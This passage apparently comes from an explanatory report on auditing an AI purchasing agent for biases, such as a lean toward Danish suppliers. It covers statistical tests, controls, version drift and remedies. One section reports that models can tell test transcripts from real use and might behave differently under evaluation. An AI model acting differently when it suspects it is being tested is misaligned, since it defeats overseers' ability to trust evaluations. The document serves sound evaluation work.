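The company now fits utilities to some of the orders, say paper and toner, and uses those utilities to predict what the agent will do with laptops and freight. It should write these predictions down before the agent runs. Otherwise someone who sees the results can always make up an explanation for them, for example that Danish suppliers matter to the agent for laptops but not for freight.

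Price is the most useful thing to vary. The two offers differ only in country and price, and the Danish one costs more by a premium that changes from order to order. Suppose the fit gives Danish offers a bonus of 4 points, with enough noise that the agent's chance of choosing one is 1 / (1 + e^−((4 − premium) / 2)). The table compares this prediction with the predictions of three simpler rules. In each case, half the listings put the Danish offer first.

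| Danish premium | 4-point bonus with noise | Cheapest offer, with ties going to Denmark | Always Danish | First in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 73% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 62% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 38% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 8 | 12% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

At equal prices, the tie-breaking agent looks more biased than the one with the bonus, but it costs the company nothing and stops favoring Denmark as soon as the Danish price rises.

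A smooth decline supports the utility account, but a sudden drop doesn't refute it, because an agent with a 4-point bonus for Danish goods and almost no noise would also switch abruptly, at a premium of 4. An agent following a fixed rule to pay up to 4 points extra for Danish goods would do the same. The company can distinguish these two agents by changing something else about the offers, such as delivery time. If each day of faster delivery is worth 1.5 points in the fitted utilities, a Portuguese supplier who delivers two days sooner should win whenever the Danish premium is above 1, whereas an agent following the fixed rule would still switch at 4.

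Studies of shopping agents disagree on how much the size of a price difference matters. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* reports that, in a test of six models, even doubling the price had only a modest effect on the choice. It concludes that small differences trigger a nearly binary response and that larger ones add little. But Allouah and colleagues found a graded response when they made one of several otherwise identical products cheaper. GPT-4o failed to choose it more than 25% of the time at a 1% discount, and much less often at 10%. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so a company would have to test its own agent to find out how it behaves.

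The agent may also favour Danish suppliers because it expects them to deliver on time. To check this, the company can attach the same delivery record to both offers. If the agent then stops favouring the Danish supplier, it was probably acting on a belief about reliability, and better information would correct the bias.

### What do the utilities predict that simpler explanations don't?

A fitted utility function will predict many choices that other explanations predict just as well. If the agent buys the cheaper laptop, for example, it may be doing what the company asked. A choice is therefore evidence for the utility function only if the function predicts it better than the other explanations do. Besides list position, three alternative explanations each need a separate prediction.

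One possible explanation for a consistent lean is that the agent is following its instructions. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, a single sentence about the user, such as that they were on a tight budget or valued expert recommendations, dominated the agent's choice and left other attributes with little influence. Similarly, a stray phrase in the company's prompt, such as "we value our established partners", could produce a very consistent ranking of suppliers. If the lean disappears when the company deletes the phrase, the agent was following the prompt.

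The agent's ranking may also be one that most language models share. To check, the company can run the same orders on several other models and use their average choice to predict the agent's. This prediction can be hard to beat, since the average behaviour of other models correlated with a model's own at 0.53 in tests by Blandfort and Pawar. If it matches the agent's purchases as well as the agent's own fitted utilities do, the lean is still real, but the company has learned nothing particular to this agent.

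Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and these refusals can make an agent appear to assign a low utility to the suppliers involved. The company should count refusals separately from choices and check whether the ranking still predicts purchases among suppliers the agent never refuses to deal with.

Suppose the fitted utilities correctly predict 850 of 1,000 new choices, and the ranking from other models predicts 840. Only the choices where the two predictions differ can show which describes the agent better. If there are 50 of these, the fitted utilities were right on 30 and the ranking on 20. A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about 20% of the time, so the company has no good evidence that its agent has preferences of its own. It would need to test more orders where the predictions differ, and it can choose those orders deliberately.

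### When the test finds nothing

If the agent shows no lean, either it has none or the test can't detect one. A positive control, a change that ought to alter the agent's choices, helps tell these apart. Zhou and Ackerman used a plea for effort as a control. Kaplan used training sets with a known share of harmful answers, which showed how large that share had to be before his questions detected a change.

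A purchasing company can lower the Danish price by 2 points on a random half of the orders and check that Danish purchases rise. A known discount is a better control than an instruction to favour Denmark, because models often follow stated trade-offs only partly. If the choices don't change, the agent may be ignoring most of the listing, so its apparent neutrality is weak evidence that it has no preference. The company can check its calculations separately by relabelling a random 10% of the recorded choices as Danish, which should raise an even split to about 55% Danish.

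A company that reports a null result should also state how large a lean the test could have missed. Suppose the agent buys Danish in 400 of 784 independent choices, or 51%. The 90% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 54%, so the company can say that any lean is probably smaller than 4 percentage points. Kaplan calls this limit an equivalence bound. If the agent places 10,000 orders a year, a 4-point lean would still change 400 of them.

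### The agent may recognise the test

An agent that knows it is being tested might behave better than it does at work, or take less care because nothing is at stake. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, some from tests and others from real use. When a test transcript was paired with a real one, the models scored the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested did better than the company's older ones.

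The study measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they notice unprompted or act on it. Kaplan found that the questions that looked most like tests showed at least as much change as the others, but he doesn't rule out an effect.

The company can search the agent's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, such as the remarks about a "sandbox" or an "artificial scenario" that the scoring guide in *Value Leakage* counts. But a lack of such remarks proves little. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that don't reason in writing mentioned being tested in under 1% of runs, yet didn't clearly act as if they were unaware of the test.

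The test is better if it is hard to recognise. The company can build test orders from real past orders, mix them with unaltered ones and ask several models which are tests. It should ask in several ways, because Li and colleagues found that questions that work well on one model can do little better than chance on another.

The company can also check the agent on live purchases. Randomising the order of offers in its real purchasing software would test whether position affects the agent's choices, without giving the agent any sign of a test. The company can also compare the share of Danish purchases in its records with the share the test predicted. If the test shows an even split but comparable real orders go 60% to Denmark, the test has missed something.

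### Rare choices and new versions

Sampling works badly for rare events. If an agent makes no serious error in n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3/n. After 784 clean runs, the company still can't exclude an error rate of one in 260 orders. To show that the agent sends money to the wrong account less than once in 10,000 orders, it would need about 30,000 clean runs. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% can still have a high average score.

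The results also apply only to the version the company tested. An update once reversed which row of products Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured, and a provider may not announce such a change. Kaplan describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

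Comparing two versions takes more data than testing one, because both results contain noise. Detecting a change of 5 points takes about 1,570 independent choices from each version, though using the same orders for both can reduce that number. The company should also compare results for each kind of goods separately. In Kaplan's preliminary run, an average over seven kinds of behaviour didn't change, although two of them had clearly shifted.

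### Choosing a remedy

The remedy depends on which of these patterns the company finds. Voting over repeated runs reduces noise but makes a bias more extreme, so a company that uses it before checking for bias may do harm. Voting also can't protect against an irreversible mistake in carrying out the order afterward. To prevent such a mistake, the company needs a check on the account number and amount before the money leaves, preferably by a person or ordinary software.

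An isolated bias usually has a specific cause that the company can remove. Telling the agent to ignore the cause doesn't work well. When Allouah and colleagues told agents to ignore where products were placed, the position effects barely changed, even when the agents received a plain list of data instead of a web page. Randomising the order of the list is more reliable because, over many orders, no supplier then benefits from its position.

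Organised preferences are harder to remove this way because they can affect goods and suppliers the company hasn't tested. The company can instead limit how much the agent decides. The agent could collect prices and delivery times while a short program scores the offers by a published rule, such as one point per day of delay. If two offers score within half a point of each other, the program picks one at random. The agent still controls the facts it reports, so someone has to compare a sample of them with the suppliers' quotations.

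Audits of total purchases catch what these measures miss, but slowly. A company with 20 comparable orders a month would need more than three years to collect 784. A software vendor with 100 such customers could collect them in less than two weeks, which is a reason for the vendor to run the audit.

A second model can review the agent's choices, but Kim and colleagues found that a model from another developer may share the first model's errors. The company can run its test on both models and use the second as a reviewer only if it doesn't show the same preference.

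In the table, "inferred" means that the remedy follows from the arithmetic or from related findings, not from a trial described here.

| Finding | Remedy | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Resample and vote | Tested on exam questions, where it helps if the right answer is the most common one |
| Noise | Check before irreversible acts | Inferred from the cost of errors that nobody can undo |
| Isolated bias | Randomise the list order | Inferred, since it spreads the advantage evenly |
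| Isolated bias | Hide the cue, such as a site's name | Tested by Song and colleagues, who found weaker site preferences |
| Organised preferences | State a trade-off rule in the prompt | Tested with mixed results. Agents became more price-sensitive when Allouah and colleagues asked, but models often missed the costs that Yamin and colleagues set |
| Organised preferences | Apply the trade-off rule in separate software | Inferred |
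| Organised preferences | Break ties at random outside the model | Inferred for purchasing. When GPT-5.5 chose between leisure activities, its picks followed its own ratings much less closely once it had a coin-flip tool |
| Organised preferences | Audit aggregate choices | Inferred from the sample-size calculation |
| Organised preferences | Add an independently trained second model | Inferred for purchasing. On exams, model judges gave too much credit to wrong answers they shared |
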